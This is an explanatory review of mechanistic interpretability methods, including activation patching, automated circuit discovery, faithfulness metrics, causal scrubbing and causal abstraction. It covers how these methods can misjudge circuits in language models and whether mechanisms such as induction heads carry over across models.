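For the copying-head template, the obvious prompt pairs change the largest number, for example from 12, 97, 5, 40 to 12, 8, 5, 40. Patching the head then switches the answer between 97 and 40. But if the lab never includes close pairs such as 97 and 98, it won't find any other part of the model that decides between such close numbers. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country.

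The indirect-object circuit also came from a narrow set of prompts, in which only the subject's name appeared twice. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name as well would cause errors, and tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name on 23 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 percent of the original ones. Adding another mention of the subject instead caused almost no errors, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The successful prediction supports the circuit, but the heads that steer attention away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary", and the original analysis does not cover what happens when they do.

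The results also depend on the metric. In the maximum-finding example, the logit of 97 minus the logit of 40 does not detect a part that lowers the logits of 5 and 12. A metric can also improve when a patch damages the model. In the Colosseum example, a patch that wrecked the model and left "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely would raise the metric from −3 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.375, without restoring any knowledge of the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking the logit of each answer separately.

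Probabilities can mislead because the same change in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy can miss a useful component completely if patching that component alone doesn't change the model's top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for finding components, but suggest computing several metrics and investigating when their results differ.

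Researchers can find a mechanism only in the parts of a model they patch. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and did not trace what the MLP layers do. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Their circuit therefore explains how attention heads move the names around, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

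### Automating the search

Patching every connection by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates it. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with its value on an altered prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

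"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its ACDC algorithm on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and together they covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

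A search like this doesn't need a template and can find unexpected connections. But Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps, and ACDC automates only the last. A person still chooses the behaviour, prompts and metric in the first step, and the kind of parts to examine in the second. If those choices come from an earlier hand analysis, the search inherits them. For example, ACDC could not recover the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, because deleting them improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

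Redundancy also affects the result. If either of two connections is enough to produce the behavior, ACDC can delete whichever it checks first and must then keep the other, so the search order determines which one appears in the circuit. Someone comparing such circuits across a hundred networks could easily mistake differences in which connection was kept for differences in mechanism.

Patching every part separately takes roughly one run for each combination of part and prompt, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), so larger models need a faster method. Attribution patching estimates the effects by multiplying the difference between a part's altered and clean activations by the slope of the metric, which is how fast the metric changes as the activation changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to connections and needs two forward passes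 and one backward pass, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation. EAP-IG, a variant, samples the slope at several points between the clean and altered cases, which makes it more accurate but slower.

These methods are sensitive to settings that researchers might consider minor. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran EAP-IG on the Greater-Than task in a Llama model. The team then took the median of scores across prompts instead of the sum, and also changed the replacement activations. The new circuit's overlap with the typical one was only 0.086, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Templates derived from the two circuits would have described largely different connections.

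Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC by how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand. This is a reasonable first check, but it penalises an algorithm for finding a real connection that people had missed and rewards it for repeating their mistakes. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits probably contain both kinds of error. Grading was also a problem on compiled networks. ACDC and two other algorithms did poorly on some of them when they searched by resampling but were graded against the connections that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the connections that matter under resampling, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

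### Scores that change with the method

Faithfulness is the usual final check on a circuit, whether a person or an algorithm found it. Miller and colleagues varied how they measured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating heads at every word instead of only where the circuit didn't use them. The version closest to the published hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific words, had a median score well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit alone typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

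A circuit's score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent, which makes the circuit look fairly accurate although it was well off on both prompts. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first. In the real data, the percentages for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

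The evaluation can also include connections that the search did not select. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each part in the circuit, even those the search deleted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined 75 circuits that ACDC had found in five models and reported that these extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

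One response is to report several scores, as *CircuitKIT* does for different kinds of ablation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every replacement activation in a continuous range. This guards against a lucky choice of replacement, but a different circuit could still pass the same test.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three common claims about circuits into statistical tests. If a circuit is equivalent to the full model, each should outperform the other on about half the prompts. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the score of the network without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's score. If the circuit has no unnecessary connections, removing any of its connections should matter more than removing one added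 at random.

Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the last two, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the last. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and 50 percent in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

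These tests are demanding, and a circuit that fails them can still be useful. Both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

An imperfect faithfulness score would still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither benefited from keeping more of the network. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. For the Greater-Than task, they instead measured how often it gave a valid later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

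The researchers first made circuits by editing known ones, replacing 1 to 75 percent of their components with others from outside the circuit. The known circuits came from four tasks in ordinary trained models and ten in InterpBench, a benchmark of models with built-in mechanisms. Resampling misranked some pairs of circuits in all 14 tasks, including 4.4 percent of pairs on Greater-Than. On that task, replacing values with zeros instead of resampled ones misranked 53.4 percent of pairs, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. Using averages misranked 6.2 percent, so the high rate on this task was specific to zeros.

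They then ran four search methods (ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP), each with 30 random seeds on every task. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the results for the four tasks in ordinary trained models.

| Search method | Misranked with resampling | With averages | With zeros | Accuracy lost in misranked pairs, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
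| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Even with resampling, the score was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. Two other faithfulness metrics had similar error rates overall. The last column shows that most of these mistakes were between circuits of nearly equal quality, which makes them less alarming. Using zeros instead of resampling caused much larger losses in some cases, including an average of almost 12 points for Edge-SP.

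Geng and colleagues argue that circuits are misranked because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes its inputs. A circuit might score well because it is robust to these changes, not because it computes the answer as the full model does. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least 0.5 points, all of which stayed misranked on new prompts. Restoring some of the full model's original signals outside each circuit reversed the ranking in 96 of the pairs.

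The reversals also had to hold on new prompts, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the prompts used in the search. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of signals, typically 17 connections, was enough to reverse the ranking. But the team selected the pairs and could try up to 50 sets of signals for each, so 96 percent is not an estimate of how often circuits are misranked in general. Restored signals may also have given a circuit information that it could not have computed itself. The experiment shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit looks better, but it doesn't provide a corrected score.

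The test of which circuit is better also has limits, because Geng and colleagues measured accuracy on the new prompts by resampling everything outside the circuit. In the resampling column, the two rankings therefore share an intervention and differ mainly in the prompts and in whether they count probabilities or final answers. In the zeros column, zero ablation is judged by whether it agrees with resampling. A researcher who thought zero ablation was right for the task could take the same disagreement as evidence against resampling.

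Some evidence supports their choice of measure. The ten built-in circuits matched the full model on 97 to 100 percent of answers, the indirect-object circuit matched it on 99 percent, and accuracy generally fell as the team replaced more of a known circuit. But the published circuit for Python documentation matched on only 34 percent, and several circuits from the automated searches did better. Either that published circuit is poor or the measure doesn't suit it. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can also give the same answers as the full model through a different mechanism, so even a measure that never misranked a pair could give a rival explanation the higher score.

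## What does causal scrubbing show, and what can it miss?

Faithfulness tests check which parts of a network a behaviour needs, but they don't directly check what those parts compute. Causal scrubbing tests claims about the information each part carries. If a hypothesis implies that a part does the same thing on two inputs, swapping its activations between those inputs shouldn't harm the network's performance. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and included two demonstrations in which it exposed gaps in the researchers' initial explanations.

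### Swapping everything the hypothesis allows

To use causal scrubbing, researchers draw the network as a graph whose nodes are its parts and whose arrows show which part feeds which. They draw the hypothesis as a smaller graph, whose nodes are values that a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3". A map then pairs each node of the small graph with a node of the network, and every arrow in the small graph must also exist in the network. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired part of the network is irrelevant. The map specifies which part is meant to hold each value, but not how an activation encodes it.

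In an example from Chan and colleagues, a network reads three numbers, and its parts A, B and C feed a final part, D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D checks whether at least one of them is. C and the third number shouldn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. D should be "yes" for (5, 6, 7), so pick a random input for which it should also be "yes", such as (2, 9, 1).
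2. For (2, 9, 1), A should be "no" and B should be "yes". Pick a random input that matches for each, such as (1, 8, 8) for A and (7, 4, 0) for B.
3. A should use only the first number, so replace the other numbers that reach it with those from a random input. Do the equivalent for B.
4. Run C on a random input.
5. Compute D from these activations and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

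A's activation now comes from an input that fails A's check, even though 5 is greater than 3 and so passes it. The hypothesis allows this because D needs only one check to pass.

Because these swaps require different parts of the network to process different inputs at the same time, the algorithm unfolds the network into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. Chan and colleagues prove that the algorithm makes the inputs as random as possible while preserving the usual combinations of values that enter each step of the hypothesis. It draws replacements from real inputs instead of using zeros or averages.

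The researchers repeat this for many inputs and average the loss. They then calculate the share of loss recovered:

(*L*random − *L*scrubbed) / (*L*random − *L*original)

*L*random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. If the original loss is 0.1, the shuffled loss 2.1 and the scrubbed loss 0.5, the hypothesis recovers 1.6/2.0, or 80 percent. A score of 100 percent means the swaps left the average loss unchanged. Scores can be negative or exceed 100 percent.

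### A two-bit test

Suppose a network computes XOR perfectly, and a researcher hypothesizes that only the first bit matters. Causal scrubbing can then replace any input with another that has the same first bit.

| Input | Right answer | Possible replacements | Network's answers to them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 or 01 | 0 or 1 | 50% |
| 01 | 1 | 00 or 01 | 0 or 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 or 11 | 1 or 0 | 50% |
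| 11 | 0 | 10 or 11 | 1 or 0 | 50% |

Accuracy falls from 100 percent to 50 percent, which is chance, so the hypothesis fails. But if the second bit is always 0 in the dataset, the only inputs are 00 and 10. Each can be replaced only by itself, so accuracy stays at 100 percent and the hypothesis passes.

This matters for a pipeline that uses the same dataset throughout. A lab might analyse its first network on inputs that end in 0, conclude that the network copies the first bit, and then scrub a hundred more networks on the same inputs. Networks that compute XOR, compute OR or copy the first bit would all score 100 percent, because the three functions give the same output whenever the second bit is 0. To tell these networks apart, the lab would need inputs on which the functions differ.

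### Balanced brackets

Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that they had already analysed by hand. The transformer classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like (()), or unbalanced, like )(. They used only randomly generated sequences, which the transformer classified with 99.99 percent accuracy, and left out a set of harder sequences on which it performed poorly.

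The hand analysis had found two tests. The count test checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The horizon test reads from the right and checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. The sequence )( passes the count test but fails the horizon test because its last bracket is an opening one. Two attention heads seemed to output the result of the count test, and a third seemed to output the result of the horizon test.

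| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answers shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| A. Two heads report the count test and one the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B. As A, but the count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C. As B, with the source of the count heads' information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
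| D. As B, with the horizon test split up by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E. As D, with a corrected account of an earlier head | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F. The detailed accounts of both tests together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

B corrected a mistake in A. Plots of individual sequences showed that one of the count heads treated sequences such as )(() as unbalanced, even though they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Adding a check on the first bracket halved the loss on balanced sequences, from 1.31 to 0.65. But Chan and colleagues concede that the score of 88 percent alone would not have made clear that A needed correcting. The two versions of the count test agree on most sequences, so using the wrong one changes the score little.

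Hypothesis D was a harsher test because it allowed a separate swap for each of up to 40 brackets, and a single activation indicating an imbalance can decide the answer. One head in the first layer attends mostly to brackets from its own position onwards, but also slightly to earlier ones. The researchers had assumed it ignored the earlier brackets, and accounting for them raised the score from 77 to 84 percent.

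These percentages are easy to overrate. About 26 percent of the sequences were balanced, so a guesser who gave every sequence the same 26 percent chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, which would count as recovering 87 percent of the loss. Hypothesis A did only slightly better on this measure, though its accuracy of 88 percent is well above the guesser's 74 percent. Hypothesis F had a higher loss than the guesser. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain the network's confident answers, and they warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

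Comparisons between hypotheses are more informative. For C, the team also took the first-layer head that supposedly fed the count heads and replaced its output with its output on a random input. The score fell from 88 to 84 percent. This supports the claim that the head supplies useful information, but without the comparison, 84 percent would look like a good score, and a pipeline with a pass mark of 80 percent would have accepted both versions.

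### Induction

A test on repeated text gave a much clearer rejection. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a passage and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", a language model can predict "ley" by copying what followed "Durs" last time. Researchers call this induction. On the usual account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, so the first "ley" holds the information that it followed "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer uses that information to attend to the first "ley" and copy it.

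An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, then copies a value from the positions that match. The usual account implies that the induction heads' queries and values come directly from the tokens, while their keys come from the head that marks previous tokens. Chan and colleagues tested each claim separately and then all three together.

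The induction experiment used a two-layer, attention-only language model and considered only predictions after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. Running the induction heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are shares of that increase, so they are not directly comparable with the bracket scores.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
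|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, with their average attention to the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, but queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but four first-layer heads run unaltered for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but for queries, three of those heads act as if they attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
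| 5. As 4, but the previous-token head behaves differently around certain words and punctuation | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The low score for queries showed the researchers where the usual account was weakest. Most first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes the information that the induction heads receive. Some heads also attend to every earlier copy of the current token. This produces much the same output as attending only to the current token, but their average attention doesn't show it. Hypothesis 3 scored highest because it didn't try to explain those heads, so the researchers preferred to keep looking for an explanation. Hypothesis 5 explained more and scored only two points lower.

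This is the best evidence that causal scrubbing can guard against confirmation. A template based on the usual account would probably have matched this model, because the induction heads attended to the expected tokens and disrupting them raised the loss. Scrubbing showed that the account was seriously incomplete, and its partial scores helped the researchers improve the account. Some of the people who had proposed it guessed roughly what it would score, so they evidently knew it was a simplification. Software searching for the template would not have allowed for that.

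However, the final scores came after several rounds of revision on one model, and hypothesis 5's list of special words and punctuation may be specific to that model. A lab that wanted to use the hypothesis as a template would therefore need to test it on fresh data and on other models.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Chan and colleagues warned from the start that a high score does not guarantee that a hypothesis is right. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for failures by building small graphs whose workings they knew. One graph added four digits from left to right, and the team tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The method ranked these hypotheses sensibly. The true order had no loss. The order that swapped only the first two digits also had none, because the swap doesn't change any intermediate sum. For the other orders,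 the loss grew with the number of steps they got wrong.

Causal scrubbing could not distinguish between two hypotheses that gave the same outputs and made no claims about the steps in between. In one example, the graph checked whether 1/*x* was less than 1/*y*, but the hypothesis was that it checked whether *x* was greater than *y*. The two checks always agree for whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the hypothesis passed with a loss of zero. They disagree if *x* is 2 and *y* is −1, because 1/2 is not less than −1. A lab that relied on the simpler description could be wrong about new inputs.

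One of causal scrubbing's developers replied that the method can tell algorithms apart when the hypothesis is detailed enough. If a hypothesis spells out the steps of one sorting method and the network uses another, scrubbing those steps should expose the mistake. That is a fair answer, but it means the test can't check steps that the hypothesis leaves out.

Scheurer and colleagues found a more serious problem when errors cancelled. In one example, a graph added several digits and a final number that was either 1 or −1, but its answer was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the final number didn't matter. Replacing that number at random had these effects:

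| True final number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss, even though half the answers have changed. This cancellation is more likely when the network performs badly, because swaps then have more room to improve its answers. A pipeline that excludes inaccurate networks reduces this risk.

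Chan and colleagues give a similar example with two opposing parts. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the right answer's logit, another head subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that includes only the induction head predicts it correctly. They didn't expect effects to cancel this exactly very often, but they noted that a researcher might keep adding helpful parts to a hypothesis until the total matched.

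A hypothesis can even supply information that the network lacks. Suppose a network has to guess a bit it can't compute. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The network can always abstain for 0 points. It guesses on easy questions and abstains on hard ones, averaging 0.25 points. Now suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the network represents its own guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. Scrubbing can then replace a hard question with an easy one on which the network's guess matches the hard question's correct answer. This happens half the time and raises the average to about 2.6 points, so the network seems to know answers that came from the hypothesis.

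### Worst cases, rare cases and cost

Chan and colleagues proposed an adversarial check, in which someone else tries to change the hypothesis's score by adding details to it. A more detailed hypothesis permits fewer swaps, so errors that previously cancelled out may no longer do so. The check works on another of Scheurer and colleagues' examples, in which the network returns the first of two bits, the correct answer is their XOR, and the false hypothesis is that the network returns the second bit. The average error is 0.5 with or without scrubbing. If the adversary allows swaps only when the second bit is 0, the average error rises to 0.75, which exposes the mistake.

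Letting an adversary forbid some swaps doesn't work on the sum that is 2 too high, because whichever swaps it forbids, the increases and decreases among the rest still balance. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one commenter suggested a harsher test using the single worst replacement the hypothesis permits. This test would catch the mistake, because always inserting 1 as the final number raises the average error from 2 to 3. But another participant noted that a worst-case score probably gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

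Averages can also hide errors that don't cancel out, if those errors are rare. If the second bit is 1 in only 2 percent of inputs to the perfect XOR network, the hypothesis that only the first bit matters scores about 96 percent accuracy, because a random replacement nearly always has a second bit of 0. On the inputs whose second bit is 1, accuracy is only 2 percent. A lab would see this failure immediately if it listed the results for those inputs separately.

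Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs, and researchers at Redwood Research, where Chan and colleagues developed the method, told them they had started doing this. Researchers agree less about whether to compare the original and scrubbed outputs directly. One of the method's developers argued that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which may not help explain why the network does well on average. That objection is reasonable if the goal is only to explain average performance. For a pipeline that looks for missed mechanisms, direct comparison seems safer, because what looks like noise on one dataset may be a mechanism that matters on another.

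Available computing power limits how detailed a hypothesis can be. Unfolding a graph into a tree requires a copy of the input for every path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. If a signal can take either of two routes through each layer, ten layers have 1,024 paths and 30 layers have more than a billion. Sampling some of the paths would take less computation but might miss the combination that exposes an error. Researchers can also merge many parts into one node, as Chan and colleagues did when they reduced an early version of the bracket problem to five computations, but this hides whatever happens inside the node.

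### Tests that expect the output to change

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the hypothesis's values unchanged, while causal abstraction also makes swaps that change them. In the usual test of causal abstraction, which Méloux and colleagues used on XOR networks, researchers make matching swaps in the proposed algorithm and the network and check whether the outputs agree. Each such swap is an interchange intervention, and the share on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

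The two methods can disagree. Suppose an XOR network has one inner part that holds the first bit and another that holds the second. Now take the false hypothesis that both parts hold a copy of the whole input and the output is the XOR of the two bits in the first copy. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing can replace an activation only with one from an input with the same two bits, which is the same input. The replacements therefore change nothing, and the false hypothesis passes with a score of 100 percent.

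An interchange intervention exposes the error. We run the network on 00 but replace the first part's activation with the one from a run on 11. If that part held the whole input, the output would be the XOR of 11, which is 0. But it holds only the first bit, so the network combines a 1 with the original input's second bit, 0, and outputs 1. Over all such swaps, the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction only half the time.

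Another method, locally consistent abstraction, checks each step instead of the final output. It translates the network's activations into the hypothesis's values. Translating and then running one step of the hypothesis should give the same result as running that step in the network and then translating. The table compares the three methods on the whole-input hypothesis and two other kinds of mistake.

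| False or incomplete hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part holds the whole input | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| An idle part computes an extra value that never affects the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| One of two duplicate routes is the whole mechanism | Fails | Fails | Often passes |

In the second row, the methods that check only outputs miss the invented step because it doesn't affect the outputs. Local consistency should catch it, since no translation can recover the step's value from a part that doesn't contain it. In the third row, every step along the described route is correct, so checking those steps doesn't reveal the duplicate. Causal scrubbing does, because it runs the duplicate on random inputs, which disrupts the answer. Labs worried about overlooking mechanisms such as backup heads therefore have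 a good reason to use causal scrubbing even if they also check each step.

### When the translation solves the task

Interchange interventions are easiest when each value in the algorithm has its own neurons. Networks often spread a value across many neurons, so researchers train a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new variables. They swap the variables that are supposed to hold the value, then convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, roughly a rotation of the activations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

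Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every answer is reachable from some set of activations in each layer.
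- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Activations that identify the input contain all the information needed to run any algorithm on it. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The result then reflects what the map can do and reveals little about the network's own mechanism.

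Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could find such a map by training, which the proof doesn't show. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to detect when the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, algorithms that compare the items within a pair fitted the early layers well and the third layer badly, which seemed to show where the network did the comparison. The same algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly when the maps were non-linear. The most flexible maps also reached over 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

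The team then tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task on Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm has one inner value, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100 percent on untrained models of every size. A pipeline that trained a new map for each model and counted high scores as matches would have found the algorithm in all of these untrained models.

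There were two signs that something was wrong. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names it had not seen in training. Linear maps also came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores roughly tracked how well the model did the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

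Causal scrubbing doesn't train a map, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But it has a related weakness, because it lets researchers rewrite the network's graph as any other graph that gives the same outputs. For example, they can split one head's output into the part they understand and a remainder. Chan and colleagues call such rewriting one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. Rewriting also limits their adversarial check, since two people can rewrite the same network in incompatible ways.

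### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of axioms that an explanation should satisfy. Researchers divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. They then provide one translation from activations to the explanation's values and another from those values back to activations. With these, they can make four checks:

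1. From the input up to any step, the network's translated activations match the explanation's values.
2. Each step of the explanation matches the network when it starts from the network's own translated activations.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to any point with those of the explanation leaves the output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

None of these has to hold on every input. For the first check, let *t*ᵢ(*x*) be the network's activations after step *i*, *h*ᵢ the explanation up to that step, and αᵢ the translation into the explanation's values. The axiom requires

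P[αᵢ(*t*ᵢ(*x*)) = *h*ᵢ(α₀(*x*))] ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the permitted error rate. Researchers can estimate ε by counting failures on a sample of inputs and calculating a confidence interval.

Checking each step separately isn't enough because small errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each fail on 5 percent of inputs could together fail on as many as half. Palumbo and colleagues observe that Nanda's original evidence for how a transformer does modular addition resembled the second and fourth checks but did not include the first and third. They tested Nanda's explanation against the axioms and found that it satisfied them, as did their own explanation of a small transformer that decides whether ten conditions on five true-or-false variables can all hold at once.

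The axioms fill a gap in causal scrubbing and in interchange interventions, which usually compare only the final outputs. For instance, the first check would reject the hypothesis that each part of the XOR network holds the whole input, because no translation could recover the second bit from a part that holds only the first. The translations also need limits, because if every layer retains the whole input, a sufficiently flexible translation could satisfy all four axioms for the same reason that a flexible alignment map can fit any algorithm.

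Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The error rates also apply only to inputs like those sampled. If the second bit is always 0 in the sample, the hypothesis that an XOR network uses only the first bit can satisfy every axiom with no errors.

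## Does a mechanism found in one language model hold in others?

Causal scrubbing and related methods test an explanation on one network, but a pipeline also relies on the explanation holding in other networks. Between language models, an explanation may carry over only in part. Two models may share a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the indirect object, and may also share the algorithm behind it or the kinds of component that carry it out, such as name mover heads. Within one model, the exact components may stay the same as training continues or the prompts change.

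An algorithm and the attention heads that carry it out don't always change together. In the Pythia models, an algorithm stayed much the same while the heads changed. In GPT-2 small, changing the prompt broke the published algorithm, although all the heads stayed in place.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which copy the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, are the best-known component that recurs across models. Researchers first described them in two-layer attention-only models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then analysed 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times to test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage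 with its loss on the 50th.

In models of every size with more than one layer, most of the in-context learning ability appeared during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, but they argued that the same mechanism was the simplest explanation because many measurements changed smoothly with model size.

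Their detector had also become less specific. They had a weight-based test for two-layer models, but weights are much harder to analyse in large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. This test could show that a model had no induction heads, as in one-layer models, but not whether two heads that passed found the match in the same way. That matters because the usual account recovered only 35 percent of the loss when Chan and colleagues tested it with causal scrubbing in a two-layer model.

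### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced the circuits for four simple tasks as Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Models of different sizes tended to learn each task after a similar number of tokens. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the indirect-object task.

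The specific heads involved were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, another head stopped continuing sequences such as days of the week, while a head six layers later began to do so more strongly. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

To see whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and defined a score for each of its three steps. Each score is the effect of ablating the expected heads divided by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The scores were stable during training and also high in the larger models, generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer.

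This is a good design for a template search because the scores could have been low. But a score of 50 percent means that parts outside the template account for half the effect. The search counted only heads that passed a test for a known type, so a head with a new role would have shown up only as part of that remainder.

Tigges and colleagues did report differences. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no heads for detecting duplicate names, while the larger models' circuits did. Heads that suppress repeated words worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they helped by making the wrong name less likely. The smallest model never learned the task, and the team left the two largest out of the circuit analysis because they required too much compute. They tested the algorithm's stability on only one task in one model family, and thought that harder tasks, which allow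 more algorithms, might well give different results.

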